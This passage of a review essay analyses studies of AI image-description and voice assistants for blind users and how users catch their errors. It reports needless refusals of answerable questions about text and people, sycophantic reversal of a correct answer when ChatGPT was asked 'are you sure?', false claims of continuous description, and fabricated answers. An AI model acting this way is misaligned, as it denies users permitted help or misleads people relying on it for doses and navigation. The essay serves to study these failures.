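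A vague caption could therefore score badly under the 2024 rule and perfectly under the 2026 rule. One woman in the 2024 study wanted to enter a chapel alone, so she photographed it and concluded that it was empty because the caption mentioned no people. The photo shows that she was right. But if someone had been sitting in the pews and the caption had left them out, it would still have contained nothing false and would have received full marks under the 2026 rule.

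GPT-4o surely described photos better. Researchers gave the top score to 505 of its 550 scored descriptions (92%), compared with 101 of the 316 older captions (32%). But some of that difference probably comes from the change of rule and from VisionPal's instruction to describe each photo in one sentence, which left little room for false details. The hallucination count also doesn't reflect how much an error matters. In the researchers' example, a photo taken on a plane, misreading the seat number and getting the colour of a suitcase wrong each lose one point.

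### Grading the answers to questions

VisionPal did much worse when people asked it questions. Participants asked 626 of them in 375 conversations. The researchers first decided whether each photo contained enough evidence for an answer. With a photo of a cat, for instance, they considered "Is the cat asleep or awake?" answerable, but not a question about what the cat was feeling. They then graded the responses to the 549 answerable questions:

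| Grade | What the response did | Number | Share of 549 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answered fully, with nothing false | 311 | 56.6% |
| Partially correct | Left something out, but contained nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partially incorrect | Mixed true and false information | 43 | 7.8% |
| Incorrect | Gave only false information | 79 | 14.4% |
| Abstained | Stated that it could not give the information | 59 | 10.7% |
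| Ignored | Gave only unrelated information | 4 | 0.7% |
| No response | Failed for technical reasons | 18 | 3.3% |

Adding the two "incorrect" grades gives 122 responses with something false in them, or 22.2% of the questions.

The two "partially" grades separate completeness from truth, but the preliminary analysis had only one "partial" grade. The researchers marked the answers to 58 of the 80 questions correct, 15 incorrect and five partial, and two questions went unanswered. The partial answers may have contained something false, so the share of questions with false answers could be between 19% and 25%.

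That analysis also gave a much higher share of correct answers, 72.5%. One reason may be that the researchers counted some abstentions as correct, since they considered whether the system had "abstained as needed". The sample was also small, and one of its six participants had asked 33 of the 80 questions.

In the full study, VisionPal gave an answer containing something false to 22.2% of answerable questions. That rate includes 81 questions that got no real answer, where there was nothing to mislead the user. Of the 468 questions that VisionPal did answer, 26% got an answer containing something false. The second figure is more useful for studying detection because it describes the answers that users had to judge.

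The choice matters even more for questions about text and graphics. Participants asked 156 of these, and 54 of the responses (34.6%) contained something false. But VisionPal answered only 118 of the 156, so 46% of its answers were at least partly false, compared with 19% for all other questions. Many of the errors involved numbers, such as cooking temperatures, portion sizes and medicine doses.

These figures exclude the 77 questions that the researchers considered unanswerable, because they did not grade those responses. Between 19% and 32% of all 626 questions led to a false answer, depending on how often VisionPal made up answers to those 77. The low end is unlikely, since Huh and colleagues found that models often made up answers to such questions, and VisionPal tended to guess when text was unreadable.

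Three researchers graded two participants' diaries together and then divided up the rest, and one of them reviewed all the grades. They worked from the photos rather than the objects, and the paper does not report how often they disagreed. Participants submitted between 5 and 62 entries each, so the totals give more weight to frequent users. All the participants had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before, so the results may not hold for beginners.

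### Did people trust accurate descriptions more?

In the 2024 study, users tended to give more accurate captions higher trust ratings. Gonzalez and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each entry's trust rating from its accuracy score and the user's goal, while allowing for some people being more trusting than others. Accuracy had a strong effect (t = 11.4), corresponding to a correlation of roughly 0.55 between accuracy and trust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper does not include the average trust at each level of accuracy, so readers cannot work out how many poor captions people believed.

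Participants often knew what was in the photo, so this result does not mean that they could tell from a caption alone whether it was wrong. In 38 entries, they were testing the app on things they already knew. One man photographed his kitchen sink and was disappointed that the caption left out the dishes and silverware. A woman who took many photos around the neighbourhood where she had lived for six years said she had "a very solid sense of the accuracy" of the captions. Vague captions also received lower accuracy scores, and anyone can notice vagueness without seeing the photo. Some of the correlation probably comes from people giving low trust ratings to captions that told them too little.

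A high trust rating for a wrong caption also did not always mean that the user had missed the error. One woman photographed a church pew to find out what was on it, and the caption described a wood cabinet with "a white device" on it. She gave it 3 out of 4 for trust, treating it as a useful clue rather than a literal description. She later explained that she had worked out that the cabinet was the pew's shelf and the device was probably white paper, which she concluded was the sermon notes.

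The 2026 paper breaks trust ratings down by the user's goal and by location, but does not compare them with accuracy for individual entries. Any case for over-trust has to rest on totals. Participants gave low trust ratings (1 or 2 out of 5) to 26 entries, while the researchers found 122 false answers and 45 first descriptions with at least one hallucination.

These totals can't be compared directly, because participants rated whole entries and the researchers graded single answers, but a rough estimate is possible. If the false answers were scattered at random, about 100 of the 375 conversations would have contained at least one, and participants would have rated about 80 of those. Even if all 26 low ratings went to those 80 conversations, participants would have rated more than 50 of them as at least "somewhat trustworthy".

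This suggests over-trust but doesn't prove it. The false answers may have been concentrated in fewer conversations than the estimate assumes. A participant who heard four right answers and one wrong one might also have noticed the error and still rated the whole conversation as trustworthy.

The meaning of the middle option matters even more. Participants chose "somewhat trustworthy" for 150 entries. If that expressed doubt, they doubted 176 entries in all, more than the number of conversations with a false answer. But it may instead have expressed a general attitude toward the app. One participant said she "never fully trusted the app" and called this "a personal policy", so a 3 from her might have had little to do with the answer she had just heard.

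Participants gave low trust ratings more often when they wanted to read text or graphics than for other goals. The researchers attribute the low ratings to refusals and to the app reading some labels in full while summarizing others. Participants could hear those problems, so they may have been reacting to them and not to the false details. But the same pattern would appear if participants sensed that those answers were less reliable, so the breakdown by goal doesn't settle which explanation is right.

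The researchers could answer much of this with their existing data if they sorted the 446 complete entries by the worst error in each and compared the trust ratings. Separate ratings for each answer would be even better.

### How errors came to light

Outside evidence exposed most of the errors that VisionPal's users discovered. A friend saw the mould on the cheese, and a user who found out on boarding that the seat number was wrong gave the app the lowest satisfaction score. Another participant asked how to change the volume on a car stereo and gave a low trust rating because the app had given the wrong location for the button.

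A man setting up a braille embosser asked where the ink cartridges were, and the app wrongly told him they had braille labels. "That was crazy," he said. A blind person who reads braille is well placed to catch this error because they can feel whether the labels are there.

Discovering that something doesn't exist can take longer. *Lost in Instructions* (2026), a study of blind people following AI-rewritten product instructions, describes participants searching for panels and a slider that the AI had made up. The instructions also told participants to listen for a click that never came. Someone who can't find a part may reasonably assume they missed it, and can lose a lot of time before suspecting the instructions. False details about the order of steps often kept participants from continuing until they had corrected several of them.

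By contrast, when one woman asked VisionPal how much Tylenol to take, she could not have told from the tablets whether the answer was wrong.

People also learn how far to trust an app by testing it on familiar things. Several participants in the 2024 study did this at home or in nearby shops, where they could check the captions against touch, remaining sight or memory. This is sensible, but it works only if the app is about as accurate on the test as on later tasks. VisionPal described photos without hallucination 92% of the time, but nearly half of its answers about text and graphics contained something false. Someone who tested it on their living room and then relied on it to read a medicine label would have been far too confident.

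Trust built this way can also lead users to stop checking. One VisionPal user gradually stopped cross-checking its answers after it had repeatedly been right. From then on, she would have discovered errors mainly by accident or through their consequences.

### Refusals in daily use

The researchers graded only answerable questions, so all 59 abstentions in the table were needless refusals to answer questions that could be answered from the photo. The study does not report how often VisionPal abstained when it should have, which Huh and colleagues measured with recall.

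Twenty-eight of the 59 refusals involved text, and most of these happened because the model treated the content as potentially sensitive. Another 15 came when participants wanted to identify people or objects. About one in six diary entries contained sensitive material such as medical details, financial papers or faces.

The refusals were also inconsistent. VisionPal read out one man's letter in full, including his salary payments, but refused to read similar information on another participant's mail. It repeatedly refused to describe gender or eye colour to one woman, but described two other people's own appearance to them. One man got past the restriction by accident when his request came out as "Discord a man there".

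VisionPal refused to read clear text and guessed at unreadable text, so these refusals could mislead people about the answers they did get. A user who hears the app decline to read some letters may assume that it declines whenever it can't read something, and so take any answer as a sign that the text was legible. One participant wanted the app to say "I can't be too sure" before a doubtful answer, and the woman whose questions were refused wanted best-effort estimates with caveats.

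### When users judge success themselves

*Say It My Way* also includes a diary study of daily use, but it relied on participants to say whether an interaction had worked. Eleven blind people, four totally blind and seven legally blind, used Be My AI for ten days after a lab session. They submitted links to 363 conversations, with notes on what they had wanted. Within two weeks of the diary, the researchers interviewed them about anything the notes left unclear, including whether they had reached their goals.

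Participants considered 83% of their conversations successful when they had typed or dictated up to 60 words, and 78% when they had entered more. The researchers also sorted all 363 conversations by length and outcome into 286 short successes, 53 short or medium-length failures and 24 long conversations with mixed results. Overall, participants therefore reported success in somewhere between 79% and 85% of conversations.

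This figure can't be compared directly with the 56.6% of VisionPal's answers that researchers marked correct to measure over-trust, because a successful conversation could include several bad answers before a good one. For example, when the first photo did not show the information a participant needed, sending more photos solved the problem in 66% of cases. VisionPal's researchers graded every answer separately, so a wrong answer counted against the app even if the user got the right one later. The studies also used different apps and gave participants different instructions, and those in the Be My AI study were practising ways to steer its responses.

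A more basic weakness of reported success as a measure of accuracy is that it counts errors the user misses as successes. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave control panels and washing machine knobs, where the layout was complicated and the answer hard to verify. The researchers noticed these errors but don't say how many there were.

The reports also varied widely between participants. All 53 of the shorter failures came from five participants, and two of the 11 seem to have reported no failures. Their reports can't show whether those two chose easier tasks, took better photos, or were less likely to notice errors.

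One of the two participants certainly noticed some errors. Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed in a supermarket as $699.90, and he asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?" The app then gave the right price. The researchers note that in such cases the model may be agreeing with the user instead of rechecking the image. His question contained the answer he expected, so the app's agreement was little evidence that the new price was correct.

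Another participant asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad and heard "February 2024". She rejected it because, she said, "I knew it couldn't be that old." Both errors were absurdly large. If the app had been wrong by two days or two dollars, these participants would have had no reason to object and would probably have reported a success.

Some participants' beliefs about text would make such errors even harder to notice. One trusted the app's reading of packages because she assumed it "would not invent information". VisionPal's results suggest this assumption is risky, at least for models of that period.

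People may also give positive feedback out of politeness. In the lab, participants used Be My AI to try to find an exit door and could then tell the app whether its response had been helpful. Eight gave feedback such as "helpful" or "great", although some of them had not found the description helpful enough. One called it helpful even though she could not find the door from the app's responses alone. The researchers suggest that participants may have wanted to stay positive about the technology. The same tendency could have raised the ratings in the Cornell diaries, where participants were rating an app that the study's own researchers had built.

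Other researchers can now check the Be My AI conversations in IAM Lab's *Ask & Prompt Dataset*. It contains 408 of the 418 conversations from the lab sessions and diaries, along with the photos and a record of whether each task succeeded. Some images and passages are redacted for privacy. A sighted team could grade the answers against the photos and count how many reported successes depended on false information.

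## Spoken answers: live voice assistants and spoken confidence

Be My AI gives its answers as text, which a screen reader can repeat line by line or letter by letter. A live voice assistant speaks its answer while the user points the camera, and the user has to follow it in real time. Speech could plausibly make errors harder to notice, but no experiment appears to have given blind users the same wrong description both in speech and in text or braille. The available evidence on this question comes from related tasks, such as checking dictated text by ear.

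### What changes when an answer is heard

A print reader can glance back at a number in the middle of a sentence, but a listener has to remember it while hearing the rest. Braille readers also read in sequence, but they set the pace and can run a finger back over a digit. In *Sighted by Default*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that live assistants don't account for this difference. The assistants describe whole scenes at length, as if the user could pick out what matters at a glance and check it by eye.

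Many blind people also listen to speech at high speed. *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates* (Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner, 2021) found that visually impaired people generally have higher listening rates than sighted people. Fast speech saves time but gives listeners less time to notice a short word such as "not".

Tone of voice can also convey doubt or hide it. *More Than Just Access* points out that a relative who misreads a label may express uncertainty, whereas an AI can state the same mistake as confidently as a correct answer.

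The closest comparison of speech with text used uncertain forecasts instead of wrong descriptions. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) gave online participants forecasts as charts alone or in versions that relied mainly on text or on speech. The speech versions led to riskier decisions, but participants did not rate them as more trustworthy. If descriptions work the same way, trust ratings would miss an effect on people's decisions. The participants were presumably sighted, though, since some saw only a chart.

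### Missed errors in dictated text

Dictation provides the clearest figures on the mistakes people miss by ear. A person speaks a message, software turns it into text, and a synthetic voice reads the text back. The speaker already knows what the message should say, so they can catch a mistake by listening alone.

In *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio*, Hong, Vaing and colleagues (2020) gave this task to 12 blind and 12 sighted people. The blind participants identified only 40% of the errors. The researchers had expected them to do better than the sighted group because they had more practice with synthetic speech, but the two groups did not differ significantly. With only 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest advantage.

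Some of these errors cannot be heard. If the software writes "their" for "there", the voice reads both words identically, and only spelling out the word would reveal the mistake. Listeners can also mishear a correct description. Someone who hears "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty" has a false belief, but a researcher who checked only the app's answer would miss it.

Hong and Findlater (2018), in *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction*, varied the pauses, speed and number of repetitions. Hong's dissertation, *Exploring Blind and Sighted Users' Interactions with Error-Prone Speech and Image Recognition* (2021), gives the details. In a test with 52 sighted people, accuracy was highest at 200 words per minute with a 150-millisecond pause between words. In another test with 30 people, hearing the text twice took longer but did not significantly improve accuracy. Asking an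 assistant to repeat itself may therefore help less than users expect.

Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, tested whether a change in the audio could act as a warning. They had 48 sighted online workers read sentences aloud, listen once to what Google's speech recognizer had made of them, and judge whether the result was right. Each worker heard four kinds of playback:

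| Playback | Correct judgments | Time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, 200 words per minute | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow, 140 words per minute | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when the recognizer's confidence was low | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Normal speed, with a beep first when confidence was low | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Slowing only the doubtful sentences worked better than slowing everything (85% versus 76%), and this was the only statistically significant difference. The study does not show that selective slowing works better than leaving the voice unchanged. The percentages combine judgments of right and wrong transcripts, so they are not detection rates. Selective slowing may have helped people catch errors, or it may have reduced their false alarms.

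When the workers had to point out exactly what was wrong, they located 49% of the errors but only 2% of the extra words the recognizer inserted. Yet for each kind of playback, at least 86% of them agreed that errors were easy to identify. Most participants in the grocery experiment were similarly confident after missing about half of the wrong labels.

### Hearing doubt at high speed

An app can also convey doubt through its tone of voice instead of its wording. Akter, Swaminathan and Kapadia (2024), in *Toward Effective Communication of AI-Based Decisions in Assistive Tools*, tested whether people still hear that tone when they speed up the audio. They surveyed 151 visually impaired people, 97 of them totally blind, and 170 sighted people.

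Six actors each recorded three neutral sentences, such as "He is on a new medication", in a confident voice and in a doubtful one, for a total of 36 recordings. Each listener heard all 36 at a single speed and rated how confident the speaker sounded, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The software that sped up the recordings kept the pitch the same.

The last two columns of the table show how far apart listeners rated the two kinds of voice. A larger gap means they heard the difference more clearly.

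| Speed | Confident voice, visually impaired listeners | Doubtful voice, visually impaired listeners | Gap, visually impaired listeners | Gap, sighted listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.46 | 1.97 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 times | 3.68 | 1.97 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 times | 3.47 | 2.29 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 times | 3.38 | 2.23 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Visually impaired listeners could tell confident voices from doubtful ones at every speed. But at double speed, they rated the doubtful voices as significantly more confident than other visually impaired listeners did at normal or 1.5 times speed. The gap between ratings of confident and doubtful voices was about a fifth smaller at double speed than at normal speed. For sighted listeners, the gap didn't shrink until 2.5 times normal speed.

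Listeners could still partly pick up the tone when they could not make out the words. They had to write down the first sentence they heard. At 2.5 times normal speed, only 17% of the visually impaired group got it fully right, and 37% said they could not understand it.

Practice may prevent some of the loss. Visually impaired people who usually sped up their audio heard doubt more accurately than those who preferred normal speed, at every setting except the fastest. However, people with sharper hearing may also be more likely to choose faster speeds. The comparison with sighted listeners is less reliable because age could account for part of the difference. In the visually impaired group, 52% were 50 or older, compared with 11% of the sighted group.

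The actors pretended to doubt sentences that were neither true nor false, so the results show whether people notice a doubtful tone, but not whether they would reject a wrong description because of it. A doubtful voice, like a written hedge, gives no warning of errors that the system makes with high confidence.

The recent voice assistant in *Sighted by Default* is instructed to state what it is sure of, hedge uncertain information that matters for the task and leave out other uncertain details. Nine blind and low-vision people tried it and trusted it more than Doubao, a Chinese app with live video chat. But the new assistant also gave shorter answers and offered guidance without being asked, so the hedging may not explain the difference. Higher trust also does not show that people became better at spotting errors.

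### ChatGPT's live video chat

In December 2024, OpenAI released Advanced Voice with Video, which lets people talk with ChatGPT about what their phone's camera shows. For *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), Chang, Natalie and colleagues observed six blind people and two with low vision using it in two-hour sessions.

The researchers prepared nine tasks. Four involved objects: describing a souvenir cup, comparing two spice bottles, sorting four spray bottles by brand and scent, and picking out the chocolate with the most cocoa and the apple juice with the fewest calories. In the other five, participants looked for an umbrella in a room, the stairs or lift on a floor, and a sheltered bench outdoors, and gathered details so they could describe a building to friends and their location to a driver. Two researchers went along and stepped in when necessary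 for safety.

ChatGPT did well when an object was still and clearly in view. It correctly picked the 70% bar from three chocolates, and it told a man how to tilt a label to reduce the glare before reading it to him.

The assistant's directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear, and it misjudged distances. It described a staircase behind one woman when there was none. It sent another towards a lift behind a wooden door, and when she asked why, it replied that it had assumed this from typical building layouts. It suggested looking for an umbrella in a bed, but the room had no bed. Because it kept no reliable record of where people had been, it sent them back to places they had already searched and told them to turn around when they had just done so. The app displayed a warning against using it for live navigation, but the message disappeared quickly and screen readers could not read it.

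Sometimes ChatGPT answered from general knowledge instead of from what the camera showed. When a woman asked about the calories in the juice cartons, it said that juice typically has 150 to 170 per serving, but the cartons in the task had 35 or 100. The word "typically" was a clue that the number did not come from the label, but a listener had to notice it while the answer was being spoken.

Silence could mislead people too. One man said he would rotate a spice bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, then stayed silent through a full turn. He guessed that it could not read the label, but it spoke only when prompted. Six of the eight participants asked whether it could describe things continuously, and it wrongly assured them that it could. One woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times. Silence is more dangerous when someone has asked for warnings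 about obstacles, as another woman did, because it suggests that the path is clear. A count of wrong descriptions would miss such errors because there is no statement for the user to accept or reject.

### How the voice affected trust

Participants found talking to ChatGPT much like talking to a person. One man praised its "cheery and realistic voice", but later said that it "tricks you into thinking it's a human being" and creates a false sense of security, although it had been "dead wrong on certain things". ChatGPT kept encouraging people with phrases such as "You're almost there!" even while misdirecting them. One woman worried that someone could hear this just before stepping off an edge.

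ChatGPT also kept asking participants to look for information themselves. It asked one woman who wanted the ingredients of two seasonings whether she could read them off the label, and asked others whether they noticed any signs. When participants said they were blind, it rarely stopped for long. These requests frustrated participants and reduced their trust, but also revealed that the assistant had not found the information itself, which a guess would have hidden.

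ChatGPT's tendency to agree was a more serious problem. It correctly identified the scent of two spray bottles one woman was holding as ruby grapefruit. When she asked, "Are you sure it's not peppermint citrus?", it switched to peppermint citrus, and when she asked what the label said, it gave the same wrong answer. She then asked where ruby grapefruit had come from, and it apologized for misspeaking. Asking "are you sure?" is the easiest way to check an answer in conversation, but here it led ChatGPT to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A similar leading question had gotten Be My AI to correct its price for the dog bed.

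By the end, several participants had become wary. One said she would always put her safety above convenience, and the man who had praised the voice preferred no information to misleading information. The study cannot show whether the voice made people believe more wrong answers, because Chang and colleagues collected no trust ratings, did not count the errors people caught, and gave participants no flat voice or written version to compare it with.

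Friendly wording may affect trust as much as the sound of a voice does. Some people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* worried that human-like tools such as Be My AI, which answers in text, might encourage over-trust. Researchers would have to keep the wording the same to isolate the effect of the voice.

### One accepted answer in 605

Chen, Aleotti and colleagues (2026), in *NaviNote*, report what looks like a much better result. NaviNote is a voice assistant that guides blind people around places that someone has scanned in advance. It also lets them leave spoken notes for one another. Eighteen blind and low-vision people tried it in a public square and asked 605 questions:

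| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 501 |
| Incorrect answer | 34 |
| Partly correct answer | 13 |
| The software misheard the question | 39 |
| No answer | 18 |

The researchers describe one case in 605 in which a participant believed fabricated information about who a statue depicted.

Most of the 605 answers were correct, so one in 605 is not the rate at which users missed errors. Some of the questions were also requests to save a note or change a setting. Even if participants had believed all 34 incorrect answers, the count would have been 34 in 605, or less than 6%.

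The researchers classed only one of the 34 incorrect answers as a hallucination. If that was the answer about the statue, the participant accepted the study's only hallucination. Most of the others occurred because the system failed to find the right information or misunderstood the request. The researchers do not report how many of these errors participants noticed, and they did not ask for a judgment after each answer. The detection rate for all 34 could therefore be anywhere from zero to 97%.

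Speech also adds the risk of being misheard. The software misheard 39 questions because of accents, background noise or quiet voices, and this happened more often than incorrect answers did. When the software mishears a question, the user may get a true answer to something they never asked. They have little reason to suspect this unless the reply repeats the misheard question or sounds out of place.

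Participants also trusted the spoken directions when the phone had lost track of its position. The researchers had told them to walk as they normally would and treat the directions only as an extra reference, but their trust was still high. One stopped about two metres short of the destination because of a tracking error. Much of the trust was reasonable, since 14 of 16 people reached their destination with NaviNote, compared with six using a photo-description app. But one participant said the trust came from how clear the directions were, and NaviNote could give a clear direction based on the wrong position.

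## Checking without sight: second opinions, touch and disagreement between models

Users who can't tell from a description whether it is right need evidence from somewhere else, such as touch, another app or a sighted person. Researchers have also built tools that compare several models' answers or let people explore a picture or map by touch. A check helps only if it would give a different result when the description is wrong.

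### How people check on their own

Researchers interviewed 26 people for *Misfitting With AI* in September and October 2023. Twenty-five described themselves as totally blind, though 12 of them could perceive light, and the other had low vision. All 26 used Seeing AI, and seven used Be My AI, which had just come out.

Many participants had learned an app's limits by trying it where they already knew the answer. One photographed a bar they visited often, and Be My AI listed brands they knew the bar didn't sell. Others avoided using the apps for tasks where they couldn't check the answer, such as looking for stains on clothes.

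Participants still used the apps to read documents, because they could often tell when letters had been misread. One was used to hearing web addresses end in "dot corn" instead of "dot com", and another worked out that "Heetos" were Cheetos. But some reading errors sound plausible. Seeing AI read the deadline "10/01" on a work document as October 1st when it was January 10th, and either date would have made sense.

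Participants also caught errors by touch and hearing. An app described one item as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", but the participant could feel that it was a supermarket pack of corn on the cob under cellophane. Another participant rejected the description of a shirt as "light blue" because the material felt like their lavender one. One person could tell cans of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them. As with the cans in the grocery experiment, this works only when the possible items feel or sound different.

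In the most conclusive check from the interviews, a school employee asked Be My AI to read the extension number on their work phone, so that their family could reach them in an emergency. They then called the number to see whether their own phone would ring, and got the school counsellor's line. They didn't need to know the right number, and the test would have caught almost any misread digit. Few descriptions can be tested this safely. For example, checking a medication dose by taking it could be dangerous.

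Participants sought out sighted people when the stakes were high, and asked casually when someone happened to be around. One asked paratransit drivers about the colour of their shirt. The school employee doubted Be My AI when it described a vending machine in the staff room, because they had never come across one in a staff lounge. A colleague who had just opened the door confirmed that the machine was there, so relying on their own sense of what was likely would have led the employee to reject a correct description.

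These interviews show which checks people use, but not how well the checks work, since people could describe only the errors they had caught. The researchers also recruited daily and weekly users through the National Federation of the Blind, and these users may check more skilfully than beginners.

### Blaming the photo

Even users who notice an error may blame their own photography. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* sometimes wondered whether the inaccuracy was "more my picture taking skills". *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency "self-blame bias". The study interviewed six people who used tools such as Be My AI and ChatGPT, and reports that participants often blamed low-stakes errors ("garbage in, garbage out", as one put it) on their camera angle or lighting.

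Six interviews can't show how common this is, and users are sometimes right to blame the photo. In the 2025 test on product photos, about 284 of GPT-4.1's 295 errors came from photos with a fault such as blur or bad framing, so the participant who said "garbage in, garbage out" was describing a real cause of failure. To show a bias, researchers would need cases in which users blamed a good photo, and the interviews included no check of photo quality.

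Self-blame can still distort perceived accuracy. A bad photo explains why a model couldn't read a label, but the app is at fault if it made up an answer when it could have asked for another picture. Users who take all the blame have no reason to trust the app less after an error, and they may believe the next answer too readily if they think the second photo was better.

Sakib and colleagues recommend that apps tell users when photo quality is the problem. Some participants in *Misfitting With AI* said that Be My AI already did this sometimes, but only after they had taken the picture, and they wanted advice while aiming. Seeing AI did guide them as they aimed at documents, but it named the edges in view and they had to work out which way to move, which one participant said felt "like a game".

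### When two apps agree

Checking with a second app does not always help. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* photographed a room with TapTapSee and Seeing AI, and the apps disagreed about whether an object was a clock or a hat. The participant couldn't tell which was wrong, and wondered whether it was "really one of those things" at all. Another participant knew that Be My AI had given the buttons on a grill in the wrong order. Seeing AI was no help as a second opinion because the buttons had symbols and the participant expected it to read only text.

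Two apps can make the same mistake, so their agreement is less conclusive than it feels. They may run on closely related models. In 2025, Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT all used GPT-4-class models, so switching between them gave a less independent second opinion than it seemed to. Different models can also make the same error when they get the same poor photo. In the product test, three of the four models mistook a badly framed pack of Sprite Zero for a sugar-free Pepsi, so a majority vote would have chosen Pepsi. Sometimes the object itself is ambiguous. A second app that assumed American dates would also have read "10/01" as October 1st.

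Suppose two apps are each wrong about 10 photos in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about roughly one photo, and even then they will probably name different things, so an answer they agree on is almost certainly right. But suppose both apps make the same mistake on five photos, and each makes its other five errors alone. They then agree on 90 photos, and five of those 90 answers are wrong. A user who trusts every answer the apps agree on will be wrong about one time in 18. That is better than the one in ten for a single app, but comparing the two apps still misses half of the first app's errors.

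Asking the same app again is an even weaker check. One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed took three or four photos from different angles and said, "If it says 'bottle' three times, then I believe it." New angles help when the first photo cut off the label or caught a reflection, but not when the model confuses two similar products from every side. A user can also recognize a bottle by touch, and the app could answer "bottle" three times without identifying what the bottle contains.

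Another participant scanned the barcode first. If the scanner identified a can as beans, they checked whether the AI did too. This is a better second opinion because a barcode reader looks up a number instead of interpreting the picture, so it is unlikely to repeat a vision model's mistake. But the barcode can be hard to find. A participant in *Misfitting With AI* who shopped at a small Mexican grocery said finding it could take about six minutes, and Seeing AI sometimes still failed to recognize the product.

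Many people also question the app itself. A participant in the study by Sakib and colleagues liked being able to ask "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and hear that, on a closer look, it was maroon. But the new answer does not prove that the model examined the photo again. ChatGPT's live video chat withdrew a correct answer when a user asked a similar question. In *Misfitting With AI*, by contrast, Be My AI described one person's white cane as a hiking pole and kept doing so after they asked whether it might be a white cane.

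### Nine descriptions of one picture

Software can collect second opinions automatically. Microsoft's *Hearing Is Believing* describes an early browser plugin that looked for captions of the same image elsewhere on the web and offered them in a queue. Blind participants valued the alternatives partly because having them increased their confidence that the captions were accurate. The designers ranked captions by likely quality after finding that blind and sighted people nearly always judged the longest caption to be the best. Longer captions may tend to be better when people write them, but a model can produce a long description that is wrong.

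Chen and colleagues (2025) used alternatives for the opposite purpose, to make people suspicious when models disagreed. Their 15 blind participants had all used AI describers before. Nine were totally blind and six had some light perception.

The researchers chose nine pictures likely to produce conflicting descriptions, six from VizWiz and three from Reddit. Three of the nine were maps or graphs, which models often misread; three were poor-quality photos; and three called for an opinion, such as whether a room's decor went together. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described every picture three times, which gave nine descriptions per picture. Newer models have since replaced all three.

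Each participant went through all nine pictures and got the information in one of three forms:

- One description by one model.
- A list of all nine descriptions.
- A merged description with a summary. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke the nine descriptions into single facts and combined them, joining conflicting versions with "or". It then listed what the models agreed on, what they disagreed on and what only some of them mentioned.

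Every participant used each form for three pictures, one of each kind, for a total of 45 trials per form. Participants first heard a scenario, such as having found a bottle without knowing what it was. They then had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable and explain why. "Unreliable" covered claims that were probably false, claims that nobody could verify from the picture, and opinions. Two researchers sorted the flagged claims, and the team compared the factual ones with the picture.

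| | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, correctly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims, correctly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims, wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **All flags** | **24** | **101** | **118** |
| Mean flags per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
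| Mean perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With one description, participants flagged only seven false claims in 45 trials, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult pictures. With maps and graphs, they flagged four in 15 trials. The merged version raised the number to 29.

There is no sign that people who flagged more claims did so more carelessly. Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, 18 of 23 flags were right with one description (78%), 69 of 86 with the list (80%) and 91 of 104 with the merged version (88%). The apparent improvement could be chance, because with only 23 flags in the first group, one flag changes the percentage by four points.

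Unreliable claims are probably rarer in daily use, which would lower these shares. Suppose a user flags half of all unreliable claims and 5% of sound ones. If 160 of 400 claims are unreliable, the user flags 80 of them and 12 sound ones, so 87% of the flags are right. If only 20 of the 400 are unreliable, the same user flags 10 of them and 19 sound ones, so 34% of the flags are right.

### What "4.9 times" counts

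Chen and colleagues report that their merged version increased people's ability to identify unreliable claims 4.9-fold. This figure compares the mean number of flags per picture, which was 2.62 with the merged version and 0.53 without it. These counts include opinions, irrelevant comments and reliable claims that people flagged by mistake.

Removing those does not make the increase smaller. Correct flags rose 5.1-fold, from 18 to 91, and correctly flagged false claims rose ninefold, from seven to 63. The main problem is that the three forms contained different numbers of claims. The paper does not report how many errors were in each form, so it gives no detection rates.

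If a description contains four unreliable claims and the user flags one, the detection rate is 25%. Nine such descriptions contain 36 unreliable claims, counting repeats. If the user flags four of those, the number of flags has quadrupled but the detection rate has fallen to 11%. By the same logic, the merged version raised the detection rate only if it contained less than about five times as many unreliable claims as the single description. That seems likely, since merging removes repeats, but the published counts can't confirm it. For the list, the limit is 3.8 times, which nine full descriptions could easily exceed if every repeated error counts.

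The comparison may also have introduced some of the errors that participants caught. If GPT-4o correctly describes a chair and Gemini calls it a bed, a person who reads both descriptions can flag the bed, but a person who reads only GPT-4o's has no such error to catch. And when two claims contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so a user can be right to flag the conflict without knowing which claim to believe.

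The method is still useful. Someone who learns that three models disagree about a dose knows not to take the tablet yet, which they would not have known from a single confident answer. But "4.9 times as many flags" does not mean "4.9 times as likely to catch an error".

### What made people doubt

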